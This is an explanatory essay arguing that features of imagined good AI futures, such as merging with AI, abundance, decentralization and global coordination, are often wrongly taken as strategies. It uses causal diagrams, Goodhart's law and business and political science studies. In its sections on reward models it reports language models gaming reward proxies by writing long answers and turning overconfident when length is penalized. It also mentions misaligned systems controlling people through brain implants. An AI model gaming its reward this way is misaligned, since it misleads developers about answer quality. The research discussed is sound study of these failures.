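# Features of good AI futures mistaken for strategies to reach them

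## What the error is

Writers on AI strategy ask what governments, companies and researchers should do now so that the arrival of very capable AI goes well. Many of them picture a future in which it did go well, notice some property of that future, and recommend pursuing that property. For example, one might argue that in good futures people have merged with AI, so we should work on merging.

People in good futures may well have merged with AI, but the recommendation to work on merging also depends on that work making a good future more likely. That causal claim could be false even if every good future had merged people in it. Perhaps they merged late, after the machines had proved trustworthy and the dangerous years were over. Merging would then be something a civilization is free to do once it has succeeded, and doing it sooner would not have made the civilization successful.

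In this report, a feature is a property that people expect good futures to have, whether or not it helps cause them. A lever is something people can change now to make a good future more likely. The error is treating a feature as a lever only because it is a feature. Some features are also levers, so an argument can make this error and still arrive at good advice by luck.

Four features come up especially often. Merging means joining human minds and AI systems so closely that they act as one agent, usually through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. Abundance is material wealth so great that scarcity no longer constrains most people's lives. Decentralization is the spread of AI capability and power among many actors. Global coordination means that states and companies agree on how to develop AI and comply with what they agreed.

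### The logical form

Let G stand for "the future is good" and F for "the feature is present". The argument is then:

1. If G, then F.
2. We want G.
3. So we should bring about F.

Line 1 does imply that a future without F is not good. This probably makes the argument persuasive, because F then looks like a requirement, and a requirement looks like something to bring about.

A patient who has recovered from pneumonia has a normal temperature. The error is like that of a doctor who concludes from this that the job is to bring a sick patient's temperature down. Paracetamol can often do that in an hour or two, but the infection in the patient's lungs will carry on as before.

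Logicians call a related mistake affirming the consequent, as in concluding that a patient must have recovered because her temperature is normal. The strategic argument goes a step further because it concerns an F that somebody has produced on purpose, and even a perfectly reliable sign can fail when it is produced that way. Suppose that in some valley the barometer falls before every storm and at no other time. A falling needle would be excellent evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger would not make it rain. Writers on causation use the notation do(F) for bringing F about deliberately, to distinguish it from observing that F has occurred.

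Line 1 also leaves open why F and G go together. A good future might produce F, as recovery produces a normal temperature. A third factor might produce both. F might help produce G. Or F might be part of what people mean by a good future. A world without hunger is good partly because nobody in it is hungry, and feeding people is worth doing whether or not it improves anything else. Line 1 is true in all these cases. Line 3, read as strategy, requires that F help produce G, and by enough to justify spending people's time and money on F rather than on something else.

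Line 1 may itself be doubtful. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that people should not aim at a specific utopian vision, because they know too little about what the best future is and might lock in mistakes they cannot yet see. Even if someone answered this objection completely and knew for certain that good futures contain F, line 3 would still not follow from line 1.

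### Necessary, sufficient and helpful conditions

A condition is necessary if the result never occurs without it, as fuel is for running a petrol engine. A condition is sufficient if the result always follows from it. Switching off the electricity at the mains is sufficient to put out the kitchen light, but it is not necessary, since a dead bulb would do the same. A condition is helpful if it makes the result more likely without guaranteeing it. Wearing a seat belt helps people survive car crashes, though some people die wearing one and others survive without one.

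A strategy only has to help bring about a good future. An opponent of merging therefore proves little by describing a good future without merging, or a terrible future with a great deal of it. Those cases show that merging is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good future, but it could still help, just as seat belts help people survive crashes without being necessary or sufficient for survival.

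Advocates who call a feature necessary have also often proved less than they seem to have. Fuel is necessary for driving, and it is in the tank beforehand and helps power the car. A normal temperature is necessary for having recovered from pneumonia, since nobody has recovered without one, but it arrives with the recovery. "If G, then F" is true in both cases, and readers tend to take "necessary" in the sense that applies to fuel.

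Even if a feature helps bring about a good future, as fuel helps a car run, whether to pursue it now depends on what else is missing and what has to come first. Adding fuel won't start a car with a dead battery. Every house needs a roof, but a builder can't put it on until the walls are up.

### Alignment as the usual common cause

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend. This is hard even though developers write the code and choose the training, because training works on behaviour rather than directly on goals. Developers reward outputs that look good to the judges, and once a system's work goes beyond what the judges can follow, they may reward work that only looks good. A system can also behave well throughout training for reasons that lead it away from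 the intended goal in other situations. The standard comparison is evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception.

Some researchers have become calmer about the problem. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for the change in mood is that language models pick up a working grasp of human values from their training text. Another is that developers release one model after another and can correct mistakes in between. Others in the article are more worried. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment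 team there, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models at the time were not really superhuman.

Alignment is the usual candidate for a common cause because much else in a good future seems to depend on it. Superintelligent systems that did what people intended could do the research and production needed for abundance. People could connect their brains to such systems without giving control to something with other goals. Many groups could own powerful AI without any of it acting against its owners, and states could use it to draft agreements and check that others were keeping them. Alignment would also have kept everyone alive. Someone looking back from that future would find all these features alongside the good outcome, whether or not any of them had helped to cause it.

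Some of these features are worthless or dangerous without alignment. A reply in the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* objects to merging with AI because it is a bad idea to give an unaligned system access to your neural state. The essay *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a similar point about decentralization, arguing that hard alignment problems need deep solutions even if progress is gradual and AI is widely spread. Its author is not very confident in the arguments but reports having seen no convincing reply.

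People disagree about how much alignment a good future requires. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview (*Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris 2019) that he used to think an AI system had to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had come to think that less was required. A system that respects people's short-term preferences well enough leaves them able to correct course later, and to do that it mainly has to understand what it means for them to stay informed and in control. If Christiano is right, people who have such systems can decide about merging later, when they know more and have help from systems they have reason to trust.

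The common-cause explanation fits some of the four features better than others, and it fits global coordination worst. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but will not arrive without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that societies accept elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination, along with heavy investment in safety work, could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. On their view, coordination comes first and helps produce alignment, which would make it a strategy for reaching a good future. A world could also solve alignment and still have power in very few hands, because a system that faithfully pursues its user's goals will do so for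 a dictator.

### Two mistakes that resemble it

The error about features differs from wishful thinking, which is believing something because one would like it to be true. A person who expects merging to work out because the alternative is too grim to think about is thinking wishfully. But someone can make the error about features without being optimistic. They can put the odds of a good future at one in twenty, consider merging extremely difficult, and still argue that the effort should go into merging because good futures contain it. More realistic odds would correct the wishful thinking but wouldn't change this argument.

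The error also resembles a fault well known in business schools. In *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011), Richard Rumelt, a professor of management, lists "mistaking goals for strategy" among the marks of bad strategy. He describes the head of a graphic-arts company whose "20/20 plan" called for revenue to grow 20% a year with a profit margin of at least 20%. When Rumelt asked what would have to happen for the company to get there, the man talked about the will to win. Rumelt says a strategy needs at least a diagnosis of the obstacle, a guiding policy for dealing with it, and coherent actions to carry out the policy.

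A merging programme can look respectable next to the 20/20 plan. It can have engineers, surgeons, a budget and a timetable, and these may add up to a sound plan for reaching F. But it lacks an account of how F would lead to a good future, and a detailed schedule for building implants makes that gap easy to miss. The diagnosis step in Rumelt's scheme would expose the gap, because anyone who identifies the obstacle as AI systems pursuing unintended goals then has to explain how an implant would help.

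Having a goal in mind is not itself a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a plan built around a joint regulatory regime for AI, criticizes the opposite fault of proposing policies without one. It asks readers who hear a politician propose a data center ban or a retraining scheme to consider whether that person has any vision of where it all ends up. The question is fair, because a policy with no goal is hard to judge, but an advocate who has a goal still needs to explain how to reach it.

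### Reading an argument before charging it

No AI researcher seems to have set out the error in general terms when these arguments first circulated. The diagnosis takes the invalid inference from logic, the difference between seeing F and producing it from work on causation, and the complaint about goals from Rumelt. The closest remarks in writing on AI are only about merging. The reply that warns against giving an unaligned system access to one's brain also calls merging "under-defined". Together, these two complaints come close to the general point, because merging cannot be the way to get alignment if alignment has to come first, and nobody can say what merging would cause if nobody can say what it consists of.

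*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* quotes a passage on Elon Musk's hopes for brain implants that shows how a feature of a good future can be mistaken for a strategy to reach it. Musk imagines AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind that feels like part of you, so that when it solves a problem, you think you solved it yourself. This describes how a successful merger would feel, but an implant serving somebody else's goals might feel the same.

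Much of what people say about merging doesn't make this error, because they aren't inferring that merging is a way to reach a good future. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), D. Scott Phoenix told the audience at TED 2026 that people will eventually accept brain chips because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with." That is a forecast about competition, and it could come true in a bad future as easily as in a good one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Taken alone, the remark ranks outcomes and expresses a hope, and people don't have to explain how to bring about a feature of the future in order to hope for it.

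Other statements do make a causal claim, so the question is whether that claim is true. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay, argues that humans can hardly keep their collective grasp on the world without new technologies, including a faster fusion of people and machines. It also quotes Altman as seeing only two possibilities: a successful merge, or a humanity that fades away after giving rise to digital intelligence. If those were the only possibilities, humans would have to merge with machines to survive, but one would still need to show that starting now makes a successful merge more likely.

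The question that opened the forum thread is an even better example of why close reading matters. The person who posted it asked whether connecting AI models to human brains could help the models understand human values. That person named an intervention and said how it is supposed to help. The idea may fail, for instance because a system can understand what people value without caring about it, but that is an objection to the proposed mechanism, which experiments could help test.

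## What probability and causal diagrams show

Line 1 of the argument, "if G, then F", means that P(F given G), the probability that feature F is present if the future is good, is at or near 1. Two other probabilities sound similar. P(G given F) is the probability that the future is good if F turns out to be present, and P(G given do(F)) is the probability that the future is good if somebody deliberately brings F about.

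P(F given G) and P(G given F) can be very far apart. Nearly every good future has electricity, so P(electricity given G) is close to 1. Plenty of terrible futures have electricity too, and a visitor who knew only that the lights worked would have learned very little about how people were living. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

P(G given F) / P(G) = P(F given G) / P(F)

F is therefore a good sign only if it is more common in good futures than in futures generally. Someone who has pictured only good futures may have a fair idea of P(F given G) but no idea of P(F).

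Anyone deciding whether to work on F needs to compare P(G given do(F)), the probability of a good future if someone brings F about, with the probability of a good future if nobody does. F is a lever if the first probability is higher. P(G given F) is the right probability for a forecaster who has just learned that F happened, but it can badly mislead a planner.

### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the mathematics that distinguishes these questions. Ordinary probability can express the chance that it rained given that we see wet grass. As Pearl explained in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009), the printed version of a 1996 lecture, it cannot express the chance that it rained given that we make the grass wet. Everybody knows that wetting the grass with a hose doesn't change the chance that it rained,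 but the rules of probability don't supply that answer, so Pearl added the symbol do() and worked out rules for it.

The lecture describes a bug that appeared when programmers first tried to give computers causal knowledge. A computer is given two true rules, that wet grass means it has rained and that breaking a certain bottle will wet the grass. It concludes that breaking the bottle means it has rained. The argument for merging with AI can go wrong in the same way. Its premises are that if people have merged with AI, the future probably went well, and that a big enough programme would get people merged. Its conclusion is that a big enough programme would probably make the future go well.

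Pearl treats a model as a set of separate mechanisms, one for each variable. The do() operation sets a variable by removing the mechanism that normally controls it and leaving the others in place. Suppose one component of a circuit doubles X to give Y, and another adds 1 to Y to give Z. If an engineer forces Y to 0, Z becomes 1, but X keeps its value because the doubling component no longer controls Y. Someone who had only the equation Y = 2X might wrongly deduce that X must now be 0.

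Pearl makes a related complaint about how economists evaluate taxes. Their models use data from years when governments changed taxes in response to the economy or political pressure. To predict the effect of a deliberate tax change, economists have to remove those influences on taxes from the model. The same applies to features of good futures. In most good futures where people merge with machines, they presumably do so for a reason, such as the machines having proved trustworthy. A programme to produce merging by a target date would bring it about without that reason.

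### What could lie behind the pattern

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. F could be common in good futures under several different diagrams, and whether to pursue F depends on which diagram is correct.

The arrow may run from the feature (F) to the good future (G), meaning that the feature helps bring the good future about. For example, families who survive house fires tend to have smoke alarms, and fitting alarms in more houses saves lives. If a feature of good futures works this way, the advice to pursue it is sound but may be incomplete.

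The arrow may also run from G to F, so that the good outcome causes the feature. Teams hold parades because they won the championship, and a team that held its parade a week early would still have to play the final. For the arrow to run this way, "good" has to mean something like "the dangerous period ended well", because the whole future can't turn out well before part of it has happened. Merging could then be a result of that period ending well.

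If F and G have a common cause, the diagram has a third factor with one arrow to F and another to G. Alignment is the usual candidate for that factor.

Studying only good futures can create a correlation that doesn't exist among futures in general. Suppose that easy alignment and coordination between states are independent, that each has probability one half, and that a future is good exactly when at least one of them occurs. Alignment is then easy in all of the good futures without coordination, but in only half of those with it. Someone who studied only good futures would find that coordination goes along with hard alignment, and might advise against it. Yet in this example coordination has no effect on how hard alignment is, and it makes the future good whenever alignment is hard. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) illustrates it with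 two independent coins that become dependent once a witness reports that at least one of them is a tail.

F and G can also reinforce each other. An arms agreement that holds for a few years builds trust between states, which makes another agreement easier. A diagram can show this by giving each variable a date, so that an agreement in one year has an arrow to trust in the next, and trust has an arrow to an agreement the year after. Someone deciding what to do now needs to know how strong the earliest arrow is. It may be weak even if good futures end up with many agreements, since most of those agreements could have come late and resulted from things already going well.

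In the last case, the cause is a present expectation, although it can look as if the future is affecting the past. A couple who expect an inheritance may stop saving years before they receive it, and their expectation would change their behaviour even if the money never came. A diagram therefore needs separate variables for the expectation and the inheritance. Similarly, a feature that is impossible to build now could still do some good because people believe it is coming, as some hope the prospect of abundance will. Making that belief credible would then help, but this is a different task from building the feature.

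### A feature that does nothing

Suppose people solve alignment (A) with probability 0.3. The future is good with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.05 if they don't. The feature F occurs with probability 0.9 if they solve alignment and 0.2 if they don't. F has no effect on anything. These numbers are arbitrary, and the same point could be made with others.

Out of 1,000 such futures, 300 have alignment. Of these, 240 are good, and 216 of the good ones have F. Of the 700 without alignment, 35 are good, and 7 of the good ones have F. Altogether, 223 of the 275 good futures have F, so P(F given G) is 0.81. An observer would be right to say that good futures usually have F.

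F occurs in 410 of the 1,000 futures, and 223 of those are good, so P(G given F) is 0.54. Of the 590 futures without F, 52 are good, so P(G given not F) is 0.09. Futures with F are about six times as likely to be good as futures without it. But forcing F to occur in all 1,000 futures leaves the number of good ones at 275, so P(G given do(F)) is 0.275, the same as P(G).

The difference comes from what F indicates about alignment. Seeing F raises the probability of alignment from 0.3 to 0.66, because F mostly happens in aligned futures. Forcing F leaves the probability of alignment at 0.3. The two calculations are otherwise identical:

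P(G given F) = 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.54

P(G given do(F)) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.275

Pearl calls the general rule truncated factorization. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For an intervention, one deletes the factor for the variable being set and keeps the rest. Here the product is P(A) × P(F given A) × P(G given A and F), and do(F) deletes the middle factor. The rule holds for diagrams without loops in which the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent.

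### Harm that looks like help

A small change makes F harmful. Suppose that F is merging and that an implant gives a misaligned system one more way to control people. When alignment fails, the future is now good with probability 0.02 if F is present and 0.0575 if F is absent. Everything else stays the same, including the overall probability of a good future.

P(G given F) falls only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.53, and futures with merging are still far more likely to be good than futures without it. But forcing F on everyone now gives a good future with probability 0.254, while preventing F gives 0.280. A planner who trusted the correlation would promote F and make a good future less likely. The harm hardly affects the correlation because F occurs mostly in aligned futures, where it is harmless, and nearly all of the few futures it does harm would have been bad anyway.

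The correlation can mislead in the opposite direction too. Suppose governments can order an emergency shutdown of the largest AI systems. They do so with probability 0.1 if alignment is solved and 0.8 if it isn't. When alignment fails, the future is good with probability 0.06 with a shutdown and 0.01 without one. Ordering the shutdown raises the chance of a good future, even though only about a fifth of good futures contain a shutdown and futures with one are much worse on average, just as streets with fire engines have more burning houses.

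| | F does nothing | F does harm | Shutdown helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(feature given G) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| P(G given feature) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| P(G given no feature) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| P(G given do(feature)) | 0.275 | 0.254 | 0.282 |
| P(G given do(no feature)) | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.247 |

A list of things to pursue based on what good futures contain would therefore include a useless feature and a harmful one, and omit the shutdown, which works. Such lists tend to miss emergency measures in particular, because these measures are often unnecessary in the futures that go best.

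### Causal Goodhart

Acting on something that correlates with a goal but doesn't cause it will not move the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) calls this failure causal Goodhart. It is one of four ways the taxonomy separates in which Goodhart's law can apply. People usually quote the law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The example of causal Goodhart is a person who wants to be taller, notices that taller people tend to be better at basketball, and starts practising basketball.

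The other three kinds also have basketball examples:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height really does help in basketball, but someone who picks players by height alone also picks up everything about them that has nothing to do with skill, so a random seven-footer will probably be worse than a star who is 6'3".
- Extremal Goodhart happens when a measure reaches values at which the old relationship breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
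- Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own, such as hopeful players who lie about their height.

None of these reasons explains why basketball practice doesn't make people taller. It doesn't work on the first day or after ten years, even with perfect measurement and no cheating.

According to Garrabrant, you can recognize the causal kind because it disappears if you only select cases with a high value of the measure instead of producing the high value yourself. A person who needs a tall friend to reach a shelf could do well by asking at the basketball court. Similarly, someone who could choose which of the 1,000 futures to live in, knowing only whether each contained F, should choose one with F. Nobody can choose this way, because people have only one future and can influence it only through what they do.

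In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of this error and found that most examples of any kind sounded obnoxious, like eating caviar to become rich. People usually notice the error when the real cause is as familiar as money, but they have a harder time when they are thinking about a civilization nobody has seen.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) subdivides the causal kind by where the person intervenes. In metric manipulation, the person sets the measure directly, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them. Building implants to merge people with AI is metric manipulation if merging does not itself make the future better.

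In an intermediary intervention, the person changes a variable through which the goal affects the measure. Suppose safe AI leads people to trust it, and trust leads them to merge. A publicity campaign that made people trust AI would lead many of them to merge but leave the AI as dangerous as before. This version is harder to spot because the campaigners have correctly identified a cause of merging and can point to merging as proof that the campaign is working.

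A shared cause intervention acts on the factor behind both the goal and the measure, and it may be an excellent idea. In the first worked example, guaranteeing alignment would raise the chance of a good future from 0.275 to 0.8. Manheim and Garrabrant include this kind of intervention because it makes the measure uninformative. Once alignment is certain, a good future has probability 0.8 whether or not F occurs, so F is no longer evidence of how things are going. They add that the outcome need not be worse than without the intervention, but warn that pushing further based on the measure can backfire.

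### Long answers and good answers

Machine learning has since supplied the kind of example that Garrabrant lacked. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests an example in which length is the feature and informativeness is the common cause, since informative answers tend to be both good and long. The reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model then writes longer answers that are no better.

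For Gao and colleagues this was a hypothetical case, though they had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Stronger evidence came in 2024, when Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that developers had been getting from training on human feedback (described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, 2026). Some of that improvement was probably illusory, because the AI judges that researchers use to compare answers also favor long ones. People campaigning for a feature could fool themselves in the same way if they judged their success by how much the world had come to resemble the good future they imagined.

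Answer length fits more than one category. An answer can be too short to contain what the reader needs, so some extra length may improve it. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example of extremal Goodhart, in which longer answers are better within the range the reward model was trained on but stop being better beyond it. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so a graph of disappointing results would not show which of the two caused them.

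A correlation with length can also mislead researchers. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tests whether a score computed from a language model's attention heads, which are components inside it, follows the unfairness of a response or just its length. The researchers predicted that it would follow length. They then gave the model four sets of instructions, chosen so that length and unfairness would vary separately. Across all the responses, the score's correlation with length was −0.76, which seemed to confirm the prediction, but this figure came from differences between the four groups of responses, whose average lengths differed by a factor of about 38. Within the groups, the correlation with length was strongly negative in one, near zero in another and positive in a third, while the correlation with unfairness had the same sign in all four.

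### What later formal work adds

Some recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law covers selection but not intervention. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model optimization as keeping only the cases where the measure exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold. If the goal and the error in the measure both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps increasing as the threshold rises, even though its correlation with the measure approaches zero. They call this case benign. If the error is prone to extreme values and the goal is not, the goal can fall towards its minimum as the threshold rises.

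These results help someone choosing among existing options, such as an employer with a pile of applications. They don't cover causal Goodhart, because conditioning on a high value of the measure means observing that value, not causing it. Applying the method to the first worked example would give P(G given F) = 0.54 and lead us to rate a useless feature as an excellent guide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not show that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target, because those expectations are about the consequences of each policy.

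*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the planner's problem. It examines what happens when developers try to correct a reward model's bias toward long answers. A penalty on length made a small language model's answers shorter, as intended, but the pressure to score well shifted from length to sounding sure. The model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though its multiple-choice scores held steady. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which points to the penalty as the cause.

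They also prove that checking a correction against a fixed set of answers cannot show whether it worked, moved the bias somewhere else or went too far. All three outcomes can give identical results on those answers, even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of each one. Distinguishing them requires examining the answers the model gives after training on the corrected reward, and tracking several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none for which researchers had reported enough evidence to show that it succeeded. The proof concerns reward models, and nobody has extended it to civilizations, but the difficulty is similar. The imagined futures in which F arose on its own are like the fixed set of answers, and a future in which a government or company forced F into existence is like the answers after training.

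### What the mathematics cannot settle

All the calculations above began with a diagram. The rules for do() let us calculate P(G given do(F)) from the diagram and the numbers, but they don't help someone who doesn't know which diagram is true. Pearl gives the medical example that a complete table of how often every symptom occurs with every disease would not show whether curing the symptom cures the disease. Every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test, and collecting more observations of the same sort does not reduce that dependence.

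In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported a strong correlation between smoking and lung cancer and concluded that smoking was a cause. The tobacco industry and some prominent statisticians, including Ronald Fisher, attacked studies of this kind, arguing that an unknown gene might cause both the cancer and the craving for nicotine. According to Pearl, data on smoking and cancer alone could never have settled the dispute, because any such data would fit either explanation perfectly. Measuring the tar in people's lungs could make it possible to calculate the effect of smoking, but only under assumptions about how smoking, tar and the gene are connected.

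Causal assumptions can sometimes be tested together. If alignment is the common cause and F has no effect, then F and G should be unrelated among futures with alignment, and also among futures without it. A doctor could run a similar check on patients, but a strategist has no sample of futures to check. The probabilities in any such calculation are somebody's judgement, often that of a person who already has a view about F. Strategists are left with indirect evidence from experiments, history and models about which arrows exist.

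People can also agree completely about the pattern and still have this disagreement. In the first worked example, 223 of the 1,000 futures are good and have F, 187 have F but are not good, 52 are good without F, and 538 are not good and lack F. Two people could accept all four figures. If one believes that F causes G and that nothing else connects the two, they should expect forcing F to raise the chance of a good future from 0.275 to 0.54. If the other believes that alignment causes both, they should expect the chance to stay at 0.275.

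## Experiments and field studies of the same error in business and government

Researchers can compare successes with failures among groups, companies and countries, though they cannot do so for futures. In studies of all three, they have found people listing the traits of a success and treating them as its causes.

### Groups that heard how well they had done

Management researchers in the 1960s often measured a group's traits by asking its members about them. Rensis Likert, for example, reported in 1961 that cohesive groups performed better. The psychologist Barry Staw suspected that some members called their group cohesive because they already knew it had done well, and in 1975 he published an experiment that tested this.

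Staw had 60 undergraduates work in groups on a financial puzzle for 30 minutes, according to Moody (2005) in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*. Staw then told each group, at random, either that it had "done quite well" or that it had "not done too well". Members who heard good news remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change than members who heard bad news, though the groups had done about equally well, according to Rosenzweig (2007) in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*. Another 60 students only heard and read an account of a group doing the puzzle, and they too gave higher ratings when the group had supposedly done well.

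Staw assigned the messages at random, so they must have caused the difference in the descriptions. People who know a group succeeded are therefore unreliable sources on what the group was like, though the experiment does not settle whether cohesion helps groups perform.

One objection is that students who have known each other for half an hour have little except the score to judge by. In *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, McElroy (1979) reports that he and two colleagues repeated the experiment with groups that had a shared history, and feedback swayed their descriptions as it had those of Staw's strangers. He then ran a larger experiment of his own with 164 students in small groups, each led by an accomplice of the experimenter. Some students folded paper spacecraft and others watched. Positive feedback raised seven of the nine ratings he analysed, including cohesion, ability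 and motivation, but had no significant effect on ratings of communication or satisfaction with the work.

McElroy's accomplices led discussions in some groups and gave orders in others. Members of the discussion groups, who also planned together and expected to share the group's earnings, rated their leader 2.8 points more considerate than members of the other groups. Made-up good news, assigned at random, raised the same rating by 3.2 points. A false result therefore changed people's view of their leader about as much as a real difference in how the leader treated them. The flattering descriptions had no visible effect on later performance, since groups that had heard good news did not make a larger number of acceptable spacecraft in the next round than groups that had heard bad news.

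Moody combined 43 comparisons of this kind, covering 4,013 participants, and found that good news raised ratings by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The effect was 0.98 when people gave general evaluations and 0.52 when they reported specific behaviour. All were laboratory studies of undergraduates, so they can't show how large the effect is among experienced managers, let alone AI strategists. But Moody cites an experiment in which raters showed the bias without having observed any behaviour. Someone imagining a good future is in much the same position, knowing only the outcome.

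Cohesion may still be a cause of performance. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, a meta-analysis, found a small but highly significant link between the two. It also reports that the link was stronger when researchers asked members how cohesive they felt than when experimenters tried to make groups cohesive. This may be because success makes groups feel cohesive, or say they do, or because experimenters are bad at creating cohesion in a short time. Either way, a planner who relied on members' reports could expect too much from a programme to increase cohesion.

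### Companies held up as models

Rosenzweig, a professor of strategy at the business school IMD, examined the same problem in companies in his book *The Halo Effect* (2007) and the article from that year. The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike identified in 1920, is the tendency to draw specific conclusions from a general impression. In the late 1990s, for example, journalists praised Cisco Systems for its strategy, its handling of acquisitions and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, they criticized all three, although by Rosenzweig's account the company had hardly changed.

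He argues that the halo effect spoiled some of the best-selling business research of the period. For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), the consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman chose 43 excellent American companies and identified eight practices they seemed to share, such as staying close to the customer. In the five years after the study, only a third of the companies grew faster than the stock market. Of the 35 with data on profitability, 30 became less profitable. Peters and Waterman had studied only successful companies and relied on journalists and interviewees who already knew which companies were successful.

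Jim Collins and Jerry Porras avoided the first of these faults in *Built to Last* (1994). They pointed out that someone who studied only successful companies might discover that they all reside in buildings. So they paired each of 18 "visionary" companies with a respectable competitor, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and looked for differences. But they too drew on company histories and magazine articles, whose writers knew how each company had done. Rosenzweig thinks the amount of material they collected, which filled several cabinets, did not help. Adding more material tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that all lean the same way.

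CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that 8 of 17 visionary companies beat the S&P 500 index in the five years after the study ended. By Rosenzweig's count, profitability rose at 5 and fell at 11. Collins later wrote *Good to Great* (2001) about 11 companies that had moved from average to outstanding returns. One of them, Circuit City, filed for bankruptcy in 2008, and the US government took control of another, Fannie Mae, the same year.

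These later records are weaker evidence than they look, because companies chosen at their best have usually had some luck, and their results will slip when it ends even if their practices were good. Rosenzweig accepts this but considers the declines too fast and too widespread for companies that had found the secret of lasting success. He doesn't estimate how much decline luck alone would produce, so the figures don't show whether the practices were useless or mildly helpful. He says that strong values and attention to customers are probably useful to many managers, but he objects to the claim that the books had explained success.

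A company succeeds by doing better than its rivals, so a useful practice can stop giving it an advantage once everyone adopts it. Kmart improved its stock control and purchasing during the 1990s but still went bankrupt in 2002, because Wal-Mart and Target had improved faster. A civilization doesn't need to beat rivals to reach a future that is good for everyone, so failures like Kmart's don't count against a feature of good futures. The halo effect, however, applies to both companies and civilizations.

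### Countries that grew fast

Researchers select on the dependent variable when they choose cases by the outcome they want to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested how this practice had affected some respected work in her field.

Her simplest example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had industrialized quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped a country grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour less.

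Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. She left out communist countries, very small ones, rich oil exporters and those with long civil wars. Repression was just as common in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and more repression was associated with slightly slower growth. Among East Asian countries alone, the figure was 56% and repression seemed to help. But East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year in that period, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so a scholar who chose countries by region was in effect choosing them by growth.

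Geddes did not claim to prove that repression has no effect. Her scores were rough, and she did not adjust for other differences between countries. Her data on the more advanced developing countries would also fit a pattern in which moderate repression helps growth and severe repression hurts it. But her comparison does show that the five famous successes gave no good reason to believe the theory.

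Geddes found a similar weakness in Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which drew mainly on France, Russia and China and gave a large role to military pressure from abroad. She examined Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol thought necessary for revolution. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the following 20 years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and one case, Bolivia, that fitted the theory. She acknowledges that a different measure of foreign pressure might have given a different count.

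A study's end date can mislead in the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation tends to come under control as competing groups learn that their demands are futile. His study of Chile ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 33% two years earlier, but by 1973 Chile had hyperinflation. Someone who imagines a future also has to choose an end date, and a world imagined in 2050 may look good only because of the year chosen.

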